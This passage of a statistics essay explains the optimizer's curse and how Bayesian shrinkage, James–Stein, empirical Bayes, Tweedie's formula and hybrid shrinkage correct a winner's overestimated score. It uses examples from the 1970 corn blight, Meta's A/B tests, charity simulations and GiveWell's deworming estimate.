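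Crops can fail together even when nobody has bred them to be uniform. The National Academies' chapter gives the example of the American chestnut, a genetically diverse species that a fungus nearly destroyed because the trees shared a susceptibility to it. But the chapter describes such cases as unusual, and more often the varieties that fail together are closely related and depend on the same gene for resistance.

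The corn blight illustrates the effect of copying a flaw that nobody had allowed for, whether or not the selection made such a flaw more likely. It is a weaker example of the optimizer's curse itself, because seed companies adopted Texas cytoplasm to save labour, which it did. The curse would require them to have compared many types using noisy scores and chosen this one partly because its score was high by luck.

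The flaw also depended on the arrival of race T, which Haridas, González and colleagues (2023), in *T-Toxin Virulence Genes*, describe as a previously unseen strain that differs from the older race in producing a toxin. Before it arrived, growers could have measured yields perfectly and found nothing wrong with Texas cytoplasm. An estimate that included the chance of a new disease might have been lower, but its error would have been about the future, whereas a maximizer in the hundred-state example misjudges something already true of the state.

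It is less clear how foreseeable the epidemic was. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) disputes the common account that breeders and seed companies made a catastrophic mistake about genetic uniformity. It describes the epidemic as an unusual and unlucky result of a technology meant to make seed production more efficient. Bad luck certainly played some part, since Bauer stresses that the epidemic also needed warm, damp weather. But Bruns dates the discovery of the mutation to 1961, in the Philippines, eight years before it appeared in the Corn Belt, so by the late 1960s there was some evidence against relying so heavily on one cytoplasm.

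Unlike an estimation error, a crop disease spreads from plant to plant. The National Academies' chapter explains that large uniform plantings give a pathogen more opportunity to evolve and only one genetic type to overcome, and that dense stands help it spread. Planting more of the same corn could therefore increase the expected loss per acre. Copying a state leaves the error per unit unchanged, so the corn case exaggerates this part of the danger. Mixing crop varieties can also slow an epidemic, a benefit the variance formulas leave out.

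The damage also varied widely by location. Williams reports that yields of 10 to 15 bushels per acre were not unusual in poorly drained fields. Drought limited the blight in the western Corn Belt. By contrast, if the maximizer overrated a state by ten points, every copy would fall ten points short.

Farmers could also change what they planted. The seed industry had enough resistant and partly resistant seed for about half the crop in 1971, the weather that summer was less favourable to the fungus, and yields reached a record. Seed companies went back to detasselling, and by the 1972 planting season blight from race T was no longer a problem. A maximizer that has put its entire fixed stock into one state may be unable to correct its choice this way.

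## How Bayesian shrinkage corrects the winner's score

To correct for the curse, Smith and Winkler advised decision makers to treat each score as noisy evidence and combine it with what they already knew about similar options. A maximizer that knows true values average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, has good reason to doubt a score of 85.5. States worth that much are very rare, and a fairly good state with a lucky error would produce the same score much more often.

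### The shrinkage formula

The *prior* is the distribution of true values that the maximizer assumes before it sees any scores. Suppose the prior is normal, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ_μ, and each score V adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_V. By Bayes' theorem, the probability density of μ given V is proportional to the prior density of μ times the density of V given μ:

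exp(−(μ − μ₀)² / 2σ_μ²) × exp(−(V − μ)² / 2σ_V²).

Multiplying the two exponentials adds their exponents. The sum is a quadratic in μ, so the result is another normal distribution, and completing the square gives its mean and variance:

posterior mean = (μ₀/σ_μ² + V/σ_V²) / (1/σ_μ² + 1/σ_V²)

remaining variance = 1 / (1/σ_μ² + 1/σ_V²).

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the score. If α is the weight on the score, then

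posterior mean = αV + (1 − α)μ₀, where α = 1 / (1 + (σ_V/σ_μ)²).

With no error, α is 1 and the maximizer uses the score unadjusted. As the errors grow, α falls toward 0 and the estimate moves toward the prior mean, which is why statisticians call this *shrinkage*. The weight α is also the share of the scores' variance that comes from real differences between states, the quantity Arbuzov calls λ.

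In the hundred-state example, both standard deviations are 10, so α is 0.5. Shrinking the winner's score of 85.5 halfway toward 50 gives about 67.7, which is the winner's average true value. The posterior variance is 50, so the raw score is about 2.5 standard deviations above the posterior mean, and the chance that the winner is worth at least its score is only about 0.6%.

### Why no overestimate remains

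Let v̂ᵢ be the posterior mean of state i, which is the expected value of μᵢ given all the scores. The maximizer now chooses the state with the highest posterior mean instead of the highest score. Call this state w. Once the scores are in, they settle which state w is, so

E[μ(w) − v̂(w) | V₁, …, Vₙ] = E[μ(w) | V₁, …, Vₙ] − v̂(w) = 0.

The last step follows from the definition of a posterior mean. The expected overestimate is zero for every possible set of scores, so it is also zero on average over all of them.

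This proof requires that the prior and error distribution be correct and that the choice depend only on the scores. The distributions don't have to be normal, and the errors don't have to be independent.

If we choose the state with the highest posterior mean, no other way of choosing from the same scores yields more true value on average, because every other state has a posterior mean no higher than v̂(w). Some regret remains because the scores aren't enough to identify the best state with certainty.

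This result is consistent with the earlier proof that picking the highest score always leads to an overestimate, because that proof assumed unbiased scores and posterior means are not unbiased in the same sense. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) explains the difference. The raw score is right on average when we fix a state's true value and average over the errors, whereas the shrunken score is right on average when we fix the score and average over the states that could have produced it. Neither score is right on average in the other sense.

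For example, the best of the hundred states has a true value of about 75.1. Its raw score also averages 75.1, but its posterior mean averages only about 62.5, so the raw score would be the better estimate if the maximizer could identify the best state. But the maximizer has only a list of scores, and it has to estimate the true value of a state that scored 85.5.

Van Zwet and Cator argue that anyone who singles out the interesting results needs shrinkage to reduce bias, although textbooks often present shrinkage as accepting some bias to reduce variance. They studied what happens when researchers look only at estimates whose size exceeds some threshold. As the threshold rises, the raw estimates become more exaggerated, while the bias in the size of the shrunken estimates disappears.

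The winner doesn't need a second correction for being the best of a hundred states, because shrinkage already accounts for that luck. Someone who shrank the winner's score to 67.7 and then subtracted the expected overestimate of 17.7 would correct for the same luck twice and forecast 50, the value of a random state. A larger search does call for a larger correction, but the formula makes it automatically, because a larger search produces a higher top score and the formula subtracts half the gap between that score and 50.

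*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) traces this argument to the statistician Philip Dawid in 1994 and gives a short proof. Keeping only the states whose scores pass some test divides the joint density of true values and scores by the probability of passing, and divides the density of the scores by the same number. The posterior is the ratio of the two densities, so the division cancels and the posterior is unchanged. Senn (2008) illustrates Dawid's point with simulations that draw each true value from a known prior and each score from a known error distribution.

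The cancellation requires true values and scores to vary together, as they do when a maximizer compares many different states. Mudd and colleagues contrast this with testing one proposed change several times and keeping only the tests that pass. Suppose a maximizer takes a random design from the hundred-state population, scores it ten times and keeps only the highest score. The highest of ten errors averages 15.4, so shrinking that score by half still leaves the estimate 7.7 too high on average. This happens because the maximizer discarded the other nine scores, and it can fix the problem by using all ten.

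### When shrinkage changes the choice

If every score is equally noisy and every state has the same prior, α is the same for all of them. Shrinkage then moves the scores closer together without changing their order, so the maximizer picks the same winner and its regret stays the same.

Shrinkage can reverse the ranking of states when their scores are unequally noisy. Suppose state A scores 80 with an error standard deviation of 10, and state B scores 90 with an error standard deviation of 20. For A, α is 0.5 and the posterior mean is 65. For B, α is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and the posterior mean is 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 58. The maximizer should therefore pick A. B would have to score 125 to match A's posterior mean.

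A noisy score should not always get a low weight, because α depends on the ratio of the spread of the errors to the spread of the true values. If B came from a family of designs whose true values had a standard deviation of 20, its α would be 0.5, its posterior mean would be 70, and B would win. titotal makes the same point about charities. If one class of projects is twice as uncertain as another but its real effects also vary twice as much, both should get the same discount.

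The calculation changes when states share errors. If the errors in the hundred-state example have a correlation of 0.75, the maximizer should shrink each score's distance from the average score by only a fifth, and estimate the average value almost entirely from the prior. The winner would score about 78 and be worth about 72.4. A maximizer that wrongly treated the errors as independent would shrink the score to 64, more than eight points too low. titotal warns about this kind of overcorrection.

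### Fifteen grounded and fifteen speculative charities

In February 2026 titotal published a simulation of choosing between charities when some estimates are noisier than others. Each charity's true effect, in lives saved per million dollars, came from the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for fifteen "grounded" charities and 200 for fifteen "speculative" ones. titotal ran the simulation 10,000 times.

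Picking the charity with the highest raw estimate meant picking a speculative one 93% of the time. In about 70% of runs, the top charity of the other kind would have saved more lives. Always funding the top grounded charity saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest raw estimate.

The correction multiplies each grounded estimate by 0.8 and each speculative estimate by 0.2, so a speculative charity has to score four times as high to compete. With these weights, the simulated evaluator chose a grounded charity about 90% of the time and was right in 75% of runs. (The exact share of grounded choices in this set-up is also 93%, because the two contests are mirror images.)

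The set-up also determines the average number of lives under each rule, which a short calculation gives:

| What the evaluator funds | Lives forecast | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Highest raw estimate | 392 | 89 |
| Top speculative charity, raw estimate | 388 | 78 |
| Top grounded charity, raw estimate | 194 | 155 |
| Highest corrected estimate | 157 | 157 |

Here the correction improves the decision as well as the forecast, but it saves only about two more lives than a blanket rule against speculative charities. Nearly all of the benefit comes from not being misled by the noisiest estimates. The rest comes from occasionally choosing a speculative charity whose score is still high enough after the discount.

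The corrected rule still picks the worse of the two finalists a quarter of the time. More shrinkage would not lower that error rate, because the rule already makes the best use of the estimates. To choose correctly more often, the evaluator would need better measurements.

titotal's blanket rule does well partly because both kinds of charity have the same distribution of true effects. titotal notes that other assumptions would give different results, and that someone can be extremely certain how many lives buying themselves an Xbox will save without that being a good use of the money.

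### Learning the amount of shrinkage from the scores

In a simulation, the programmer knows the prior. Ben-Haim describes Smith and Winkler's solution and then asks where a real decision maker would get the distributions it requires. If there are many states, the scores themselves can provide part of this information. In the hundred-state example, the scores have an average of about 50 and a variance of about 200. A maximizer that knows its errors have a variance of 100 can subtract that from 200 and infer that the true values also have a variance of about 100.

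**Hierarchical models.** Smith and Winkler treated the prior mean as another unknown. Suppose the maximizer's best guess for it is c, with standard deviation σ₀, and let V̄ be the average of the n scores. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains, each score then shrinks toward a weighted average of the guess and V̄:

estimate = αVᵢ + (1 − α)[βV̄ + (1 − β)c], where β = σ₀² / (σ₀² + (σ_μ² + σ_V²)/n).

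This correction assumes normal distributions, independent errors and known values of σ_μ and σ_V. It also assumes that the states are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the scores, the maximizer has no reason to expect one state to be better than another.

With a hundred states, the scores largely correct a bad guess about the average true value. Suppose the maximizer thinks the average true value is 30, give or take 10. Then β is about 0.98, the scores shrink toward 49.6, and the winner's estimate is 67.5, very close to the correct 67.7. If the maximizer had been certain the average was 30, it would have estimated 57.7. But an error shared by every state would also raise V̄, and a maximizer using this model would mistake it for real value.

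A fuller hierarchical model also puts a distribution on σ_μ, so the estimates reflect uncertainty about how much to shrink. Gelman, Rogard and Lu used hierarchical Bayes in their 2007 paper on decision trees, as Gelman recalls in *The optimizer's curse*.

**James–Stein.** Willard James and Charles Stein published their estimator in 1961. In the version that shrinks toward the average score, the estimate for state i is

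V̄ + [1 − (n − 3)σ_V²/S] × (Vᵢ − V̄),

where S is the sum of the squared distances (Vᵢ − V̄)². If the factor in square brackets comes out negative, statisticians usually replace it with zero. The estimator assumes independent normal errors with the same known variance, but it assumes nothing about the true values. With at least four states, its expected total squared error is smaller than that of the raw scores for every possible list of true values.

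That guarantee covers the total over all the states, so the winner's own estimate can still be far off. Suppose 99 states are worth exactly 50 and one is worth 150, with an error standard deviation of 10. The expected value of S is 19,800, the same as in the hundred-state example, so the shrinkage factor is again about 0.51. That factor is nearly right in the hundred-state example, where the winner's estimate is 68.1. But here the outlier, which scores about 150, gets an estimate of about 101.5, almost 50 points too low. The estimator is still more accurate in total, because it improves the estimates of the other 99 states.

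**Empirical Bayes.** The James–Stein formula uses one factor for every state, so it cannot give noisier scores less weight. Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the scores and then apply the ordinary shrinkage formula state by state. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, use the version

estimate = αᵢVᵢ + (1 − αᵢ)V̄, where αᵢ = σ̂_μ² / (σ̂_μ² + σᵢ²).

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of state i's error, and σ̂_μ² is the variance of the scores minus the average error variance, or zero if that difference is negative. Like the hierarchical model, this method assumes normal distributions, independent errors and exchangeable states, but the maximizer doesn't need an initial guess or a known σ_μ. An extreme winner loses the same fraction of its lead as any other state with equal noise, so the estimate for a lone outlier is about as poor as it was under James–Stein.

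The method needs a reasonably large number of states. With a hundred states, the estimated variance of the scores would typically be between about 172 and 228, which puts α between 0.42 and 0.56. With ten, the typical range would be about 106 to 294, which puts α between 0.05 and 0.66. Berman and colleagues give the need for many states as the method's main limitation, along with its tendency to underrate an option that is far better than the rest.

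How a method handles unequal noise also matters. Morris (2012) reviews estimators that extend the James–Stein guarantee to scores with unequal variances. The guarantee requires "reversed" shrinkage, in which noisy scores shrink less than accurate ones. This would make matters worse for someone picking a winner, because noisy options already have the best chance of a very high score. Morris recommends a hierarchical model that shrinks noisy scores more, and demonstrates it on hospital data.

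**Tweedie's formula.** The statistician Maurice Tweedie gave his name to a formula that works for a prior of any shape. Let f(V) be the density of scores across all states. Then

posterior mean = V + σ_V² × (slope of ln f at V).

f(V) is the average, over the prior, of a normal density centered on μ. Differentiating that density with respect to V multiplies it by (μ − V)/σ_V², so f′(V) equals f(V) times the posterior average of (μ − V)/σ_V². Rearranging gives the formula, which assumes independent normal errors with a known, equal variance, and true values that all come from the same prior.

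In the hundred-state example, ln f has a slope of −(V − 50)/200. Multiplying this by 100 gives a correction of −(V − 50)/2, which moves the score halfway to 50, as before. If high scores were more common than a normal distribution implies, the slope would be gentler. For instance, if the density of high scores fell as the inverse fourth power of their distance from 50, a score of 85.5 would lose about 11 points, and a score of 150 would lose only 4.

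So Tweedie's formula can leave a real outlier's score unshrunk, provided the maximizer knows the shape of f. But the maximizer has to estimate that shape from the scores, and there are hardly any near the winner. A single isolated score of 150 looks the same whether the population contains a few exceptionally good states or the measurement went badly wrong. The formula rules out a bad measurement by assuming normal errors.

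### Hybrid shrinkage at Meta

Mudd and colleagues at Meta faced this problem in the company's A/B tests, which are randomized comparisons between versions of a product. Meta tends to launch the changes that test well, so its forecasts of their effects are too high. Shrinking every result by the same fraction corrects this on average, but it underestimates the rare change that really is much better.

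Their method, Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage, gives each experiment its own prior variance. The company first estimates a general σ_μ² from past experiments. For a result at distance d from the prior mean, the method then replaces this variance with (d² + σ_μ²)/4, so that the prior is wider for more extreme results. Substituting this into the shrinkage formula gives a correction of

4σ_V²d / (d² + σ_μ² + 4σ_V²).

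For very large d this is roughly 4σ_V²/d, which approaches zero. With ordinary shrinkage, the correction would keep growing in proportion to d.

Applied to the two examples above, with a prior mean of 50, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimate for the hundred-state winner (score 85.5) | Estimate for the lone outlier (score 150) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85.5 | 150 |
| James–Stein | 68.1 | 101.5 |
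| Empirical Bayes, normal prior | 67.7 | 100.5 |
| Tweedie's formula, with f known | 67.7 | 150 |
| Hybrid shrinkage of Mudd and colleagues | 77.4 | 146.2 |
| Average true value | 67.7 | 150 |

Hybrid shrinkage nearly preserves the outlier, but it removes less than half of the overestimate in the hundred-state example. With these variances, it never lowers a score by more than about nine points.

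The simulations at Meta show the same trade-off. Ordinary shrinkage removed the selection bias across 10,000 simulated experiments when the assumed prior was correct, and no other method could be expected to beat it in that case. The researchers then tested several wrong priors. Ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction when true effects had very heavy tails, but the hybrid beat the raw estimates throughout.

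They also simulated launches that depended on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, but the analyst corrected only the revenue figure. This violates the condition that the choice must depend only on the scores in the analysis. As the correlation between the two measures increased, ordinary shrinkage became too severe. The hybrid had less bias but a larger mean squared error.

The researchers then tested the forecasts on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples, using each repeat as a stand-in for the truth. The average absolute error, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 for ordinary shrinkage and 1.012 for hybrid shrinkage. Compared with the raw estimates, ordinary shrinkage reduced the error by 12% and hybrid shrinkage by 21%. Some of the remaining error came from noise in the repeats, which no forecast could have removed.

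Meta can estimate a prior from its long record of similar experiments. A maximizer scoring radically new kinds of minds would have no such record, so its prior might be badly wrong.

### Corrections without a prior

Other methods estimate the overestimate directly. With a *bootstrap*, the analyst creates many artificial data sets from the real one, picks a winner in each, and subtracts the average amount by which the winners' scores exceed their scores in the original data. This tends to correct too little, because the original scores are already more spread out than the true values. In the hundred-state example, a bootstrap that treated the scores as true values would put the overestimate at about 14.5 instead of 17.7. *Conditional inference*, which Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey developed for winners, finds the true values that would make the observed score typical, given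 that this option won. Berman and colleagues explain that the resulting intervals can become infinitely long when the top options are nearly tied, so the three economists also offer a hybrid version that limits the length. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* gives an explicit formula for the bias when someone tunes a decision, such as how much stock to order, on a sample of data. It generalizes Akaike's criterion for comparing statistical models and, unlike cross-validation, doesn't require solving the optimization problem again for each part of the data. It relies on small changes in the data producing small changes in the decision, so it is less suited to a choice among a hundred separate states.

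### Matching the correction to the aim

Berman and colleagues compared many of these methods and found that none was best for every purpose. They distinguished three goals a manager might have after an experiment: an accurate forecast for the chosen option, an accurate estimate of the best option's value, and the smallest possible regret. As in the proof of the curse, the winner's overestimate equals the regret plus the amount by which the winner's score exceeds the best option's true value.

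Their main simulations had two options, or arms, and between 20 and 100 participants, with 20,000 runs for each setting. They varied the true gap between the arms, measured in standard deviations of the individual outcomes. One of the methods was *cross-fitting*, which uses half the data to choose an arm and the other half to estimate its value, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. Their recommendations for reducing bias and regret were:

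| Gap between the arms | Forecast for the chosen arm | Value of the best arm | Smallest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Makes no difference |
| 0.2 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | No correction |

Cross-fitting keeps bias low because errors in one half of the data don't affect the choice made with the other half. But a choice based on half the data is less reliable. With 100 participants and a gap of 0.5, their formula implies that someone using all the data picks the worse arm 0.6% of the time, compared with 3.9% for someone using half.

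The researchers also ran simulations that imitated experiments on Optimizely, a commercial testing platform, with 5,700 visitors, two to ten arms and no real effect in 82% of the arms. Cross-fitting again had the least bias when there were few arms, and shrinkage became more competitive as the number grew. Shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error with few arms, but bootstrap corrections did better with more. The uncorrected scores gave the lowest regret at every number of arms.

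This last finding doesn't contradict titotal's simulation, in which shrinkage helped in choosing. Berman and colleagues divided their participants evenly among the arms, so all the scores were about equally noisy and shrinkage had almost no chance to change the winner. If one arm had received a few dozen visitors and another several thousand, the poorly measured arm would have come out ahead on uncorrected scores whenever it got lucky, as titotal's speculative charities did.

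## Whether shrinkage can be trusted for a state nobody has tried

To use the shrinkage formula, the maximizer must know how much true values vary between states and how large its scoring errors are. If the states are kinds of mind that have never existed, nobody has scored one and then learned its true value.

### The missing prior

Christian Smith, a former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, raises this objection in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a post on the website Coverage Critic. He thinks Smith and Winkler's correction may be excellent for an organisation with plenty of data on its forecasts and results. But nobody has rigorously measured the effects of most philanthropic programmes, and some causes that donors consider are entirely new.

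He calls the Bayesian solution a *wrong-way reduction*, the writer David Chapman's term for an apparently simple solution that turns out to be more troublesome than the hard problem it was meant to solve. Shrinkage is simple for someone who has a prior, but "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". As an example, he tries to estimate the chance that whole-brain emulation will arrive in his lifetime. He first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and then compromises on 1 in 1,000, though a formula would work with any of these numbers.

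A reader on the EA Forum replied that we can always specify a prior, and asked how anyone could adjust for the curse without using probability at least implicitly. Christian Smith agreed that people can specify priors but worried about how reliable they would be, since it is often very hard to defend any particular one. The reader answered that it is just as hard to attack one.

The correction can still fail, because the proof that shrinkage removes the expected overestimate assumes that the prior is correct, and a prior can be wrong even if nobody is in a position to criticize it. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also suggests that people who know little tend to choose a prior wider than the real distribution, so they shrink too little and part of the overestimate remains.

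### A sceptical prior

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), co-founder Holden Karnofsky gave the best practical defence of correcting estimates without good data. He argues that everyone has some idea of how much actions usually accomplish, if only from their own experience, and that people who ignore this information end up trusting wild guesses. He doesn't claim to know the right prior for charities.

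Most people would trust a restaurant's average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews more than another's average of 5 stars from three. The rating site BeerAdvocate favors beers with more reviews in the same way, by adding ten imaginary reviews, each at the site's average of 3.66, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then gets a rating of 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70.

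Karnofsky points out that BeerAdvocate offers no formal reason for using ten imaginary reviews rather than one or a hundred. The number hardly matters in this comparison, because anything above 0.7 puts the second beer ahead. A poorly justified prior can still lead to the right choice when one score is much noisier than the other. But Karnofsky believes that the site once used a larger number, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it lowered the number.

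He applies the same reasoning to extravagant claims. Suppose our prior for the value of an action has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and someone claims that a certain action is worth X. If the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X, then α is 1/(1 + X²) and the posterior mean is

X / (X² + 1).

After shrinkage, a claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 100 is worth about 0.01. This would protect us from a stranger who demands ten dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if we refuse. But the result depends on the error growing in proportion to the claim. If the error were fixed, larger claims would always count for more. The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting estimates toward a prior but thought neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution was right for cases like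 this one.

Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much depends on the width of the prior. He started from an estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100, and assumed that 95% of charities do worse. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, the typical charity spends about $4,500 to save a life. If they differ by a factor of ten, it spends about $260.

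Karnofsky prefers to rely on intuition because he thinks a formal prior would leave out most of what he knows. Christian Smith finds this odd, since anyone who can describe a prior can do the calculation. If Karnofsky can't, his intuitions may not amount to a prior. That is a fair criticism of calling the method Bayesian, but the case for scepticism doesn't depend on the name. Karnofsky also had some evidence for scepticism, because GiveWell kept finding unwarranted optimism when it examined cost-effectiveness estimates more closely. A maximizer considering a new kind of mind has less evidence. It would have to decide whether to compare the mind with other designs from the same search, with all digital minds, or with every creature that has experiences.

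### How much a wrong prior costs

Suppose the maximizer in the hundred-state example knows the distribution of true values but misjudges the size of its own errors. On average, the winning state scores 85.5 and has a true value of about 67.7.

| Believed standard deviation of the errors | α | Forecast for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 78.4 |
| 7 | 0.67 | 73.8 |
| 10 (correct) | 0.50 | 67.7 |
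| 14 | 0.34 | 62.0 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 57.1 |

If the maximizer estimates its errors at half their real size, its forecast is nearly 11 points too high, and if it estimates them at twice their real size, its forecast is nearly 11 points too low. Both forecasts are still closer to the truth than the raw score, which is 17.7 too high. In this example any amount of shrinkage is better than none, unless the maximizer ignores the scores and forecasts 50, which is just as far off as the raw score. In general, shrinking with the wrong α is better than using the raw score as long as the wrong value is greater than 2α − 1. The more accurate the scores are, the less α can be underestimated before shrinking does harm. If the correct α were 0.9, using 0.7 would be worse than not shrinking at all.

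A wrong α causes a larger forecast error in a larger search, because the forecast error is the error in α multiplied by the winner's lead over the prior mean, and that lead grows with the number of states searched. In the search of ten billion states, the winner scores 141.2 and is worth 95.6. A maximizer that used an α of 0.8 would forecast about 123, 27 points too high.

When some scores are noisier than others, a wrong prior can also change which state is chosen. With the correct prior, the estimated true value is 65 for the earlier state A (score 80, error standard deviation 10) and 58 for state B (score 90, error standard deviation 20). If the maximizer assumes that true values have a standard deviation of 30 instead of 10, it will estimate A at 77.0 and B at 77.7, choose B, and lose 7 points per unit on average.

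In March 2026 titotal published further simulations of choosing between charities. In one simulation, the evaluator didn't know that the errors in one charity's estimates were ten times as large as the others'. Dividing the money among the top few charities then saved more lives than funding only the top one. When the estimates for all the charities were equally uncertain, dividing the money saved fewer lives.

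The scores can reveal some mistakes of this kind. A maximizer that expected true values with a variance of 100 and errors with a variance of 25 would expect its scores to have a variance of 125. In the hundred-state example it would see about 200, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But the scores don't show which of its two assumptions was wrong. If everything is normally distributed, true values with a variance of 175 and errors with a variance of 25 produce the same distribution of scores as true values with a variance of 25 and errors with a variance of 175. The winner would be worth about 81 in the first case and about 54 in the second.

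### When a very high score is worth less

If true values and errors are both normally distributed, a higher score always means a higher expected value. This can fail if errors have heavier tails than true values, so that extreme errors are much more common than extremely valuable states. A sufficiently high score then provides almost no information about the state's value.

To state this precisely, let π be the prior density of true values, with mean μ₀, and let g be the density of the errors. The posterior mean of a state with score V is

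E[μ | V] = ∫ μ π(μ) g(V − μ) dμ / ∫ π(μ) g(V − μ) dμ.

Suppose two conditions hold:

- For every fixed μ, the ratio g(V − μ)/g(V) approaches 1 as V grows.
- For all large V, this ratio stays below some function k(μ) for which ∫ (1 + |μ|) k(μ) π(μ) dμ is finite.

Then E[μ | V] approaches μ₀ as V grows. To prove this, we divide the top and bottom of the fraction by g(V). By the first condition, the integrands approach μπ(μ) and π(μ). By the second condition and dominated convergence, we can take the limit inside the integrals, so the top approaches μ₀ and the bottom approaches 1. Results of this kind go back to a 1973 paper by Philip Dawid.

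The first condition is that very large errors of similar size are about equally likely. If the density of errors falls as the inverse fourth power of their size, an error of 10,000 is only about 2% less likely than one of 9,950. The second condition is that extreme true values are rare enough, and a normal prior satisfies it for errors of this kind. Normal errors fail the first condition because their density falls by a larger proportion with each equal increase in size.

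The table uses the same true values as the hundred-state example but compares three kinds of error, all with a standard deviation of 10. The tails of Laplace errors fall exponentially, and those of Student's t errors with three degrees of freedom fall as the inverse fourth power.

| Score | Expected value, normal errors | Expected value, Laplace errors | Expected value, Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
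| 60 | 55.0 | 56.2 | 56.7 |
| 70 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 62.4 |
| 80 | 65.0 | 63.4 | 65.1 |
| 100 | 75.0 | 64.1 | 60.0 |
| 150 | 100.0 | 64.1 | 54.2 |

The three columns are similar up to a score of about 80, and then they diverge. With Laplace errors, no score raises the expected value above 64.1. With Student's t errors, a state that scores 80 is a better choice than one that scores 150, so always copying the top scorer is a mistake. A longer search can then make the result worse. If the maximizer searched ten billion states, the top score would usually exceed 10,000 and the winner would be worth about 50, the same as a random state.

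Heavy tails in the true values have the opposite effect, because a very high score is then more likely to be real. titotal tested this in March 2026 with thirty charities and normal errors. Skewing the true effects to the right made little difference, since the upper end of the distribution kept almost the same shape. Heavier tails shrank the overestimate, and with extremely heavy tails the top estimate was about right. titotal didn't test heavy-tailed errors, but had warned in February that they would make the curse worse. If true values and errors have the same power-law tail and the same spread, an extreme score is about equally likely to be almost all real or almost all error.

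For an untried mind, it isn't obvious whether the errors in the score or the true values have the longer upper tail. If the score is the product of several rough guesses, their errors multiply, which tends to give the overall error a long upper tail. But the true values may have a long upper tail too. If the best use of resources is vastly better than nearly all the alternatives, a maximizer has more reason to trust an extraordinary score.

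### Dawid's selection paradox

Dawid argued that a Bayesian needs no extra correction for having picked the winner, but in 1994 he pointed out an uncomfortable consequence. With a very wide prior, α is close to 1 and the Bayesian forecast is almost the same as the raw score. Statisticians of every school agree that a winner's raw score is usually too high, so it seems strange that a Bayesian argument could make it acceptable.

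As Rasines and Young (2020) explain in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, Dawid's answer was that the prior is at fault. Suppose a maximizer tries to express ignorance by giving the true values in the hundred-state example a standard deviation of 1,000. Under this prior, the best two states would differ by about 360 points on average, and errors of about 10 points would hardly ever change their order. Someone who believed this prior would be right not to correct the winner's score. The prior therefore implies that the curse is negligible, even though it looks neutral.

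Rasines and Young conclude that the prior has more influence when there is selection, and that vague priors are much harder to justify. They recommend dividing the posterior density at each true value by the probability that a state with that value would be selected. This protects against a prior that is too wide. But if the original prior was correct and the maximizer is comparing many different states, the division corrects for the same luck twice and makes the forecast too low.

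Stephen Senn gives a more intuitive explanation in *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013). Using a normal prior with a known mean and standard deviation is like having already seen thousands of true values. The scores of the other states in the search add almost nothing by comparison, so it makes no difference that this state beat them. To show how much information a prior contains, Senn drew samples of true values from a normal distribution and tried to recover its shape. Samples of ten and a hundred were too small, but a thousand gave a fair fit. In *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* (2012), he calls such priors "infinitely informative about themselves".

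This makes the objection that we lack priors more serious. A Bayesian can ignore the size of the search only by claiming to know as much as someone who has seen thousands of true values, and nobody has seen a true value for a new kind of mind.

The other scores matter again if the maximizer is unsure about the average of the whole group. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, supposes that drugs come in families whose averages vary. In his example, true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and errors have a variance of 0.5. The top-scoring drug in a family scores 3 and the others average 1. If the true values are independent, the top drug's posterior mean is 2. With a hundred drugs in the family, Senn's formula gives about 1.0 if they are all equally good, and about 2.2 if a quarter of the variance in true values comes from differences between families.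 Data on one family can't show how much families differ, so that number has to come from the prior.

*Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) shows that a maximizer in this position also needs to use all the scores. In one of its examples, rescaled to a prior with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, ten states come from one family and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 20. Differences between families account for half of the variance in true values. A winning score of 82.5 shrinks to 56.5 if the maximizer considers it alone, but the expected true value of a winner with that score is 54.0. If the errors are more strongly correlated across states than the true values are, considering the winning score alone makes the estimate too low instead.

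### GiveWell's deworming multiplier

GiveWell makes a rough correction of this kind in estimating the benefits of treating children for parasitic worms. The evidence that deworming raises later income comes mostly from follow-ups to one trial in Kenya, which found an effect of about 10%. GiveWell thought beforehand that an effect of about 1% was plausible. It uses what it calls an informal Bayesian framework to reach a best guess of about 1.4% for the people in the trial, so it multiplies the trial's result by 0.13.

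Moving from 1% to 1.4% covers only about 4% of the distance from 1% to 10%. In the normal model, α is therefore about 0.04, and the standard deviation of the trial's error is nearly five times that of the prior. The estimate thus depends almost entirely on GiveWell's prior mean. With the same α, a prior mean of 2% would give an estimate of about 2.4%, and a prior mean of zero would give about 0.4%. Applying a multiplier of 0.13 to one surprising trial is more sensible than accepting its result in full, but the multiplier's second digit is not very reliable.

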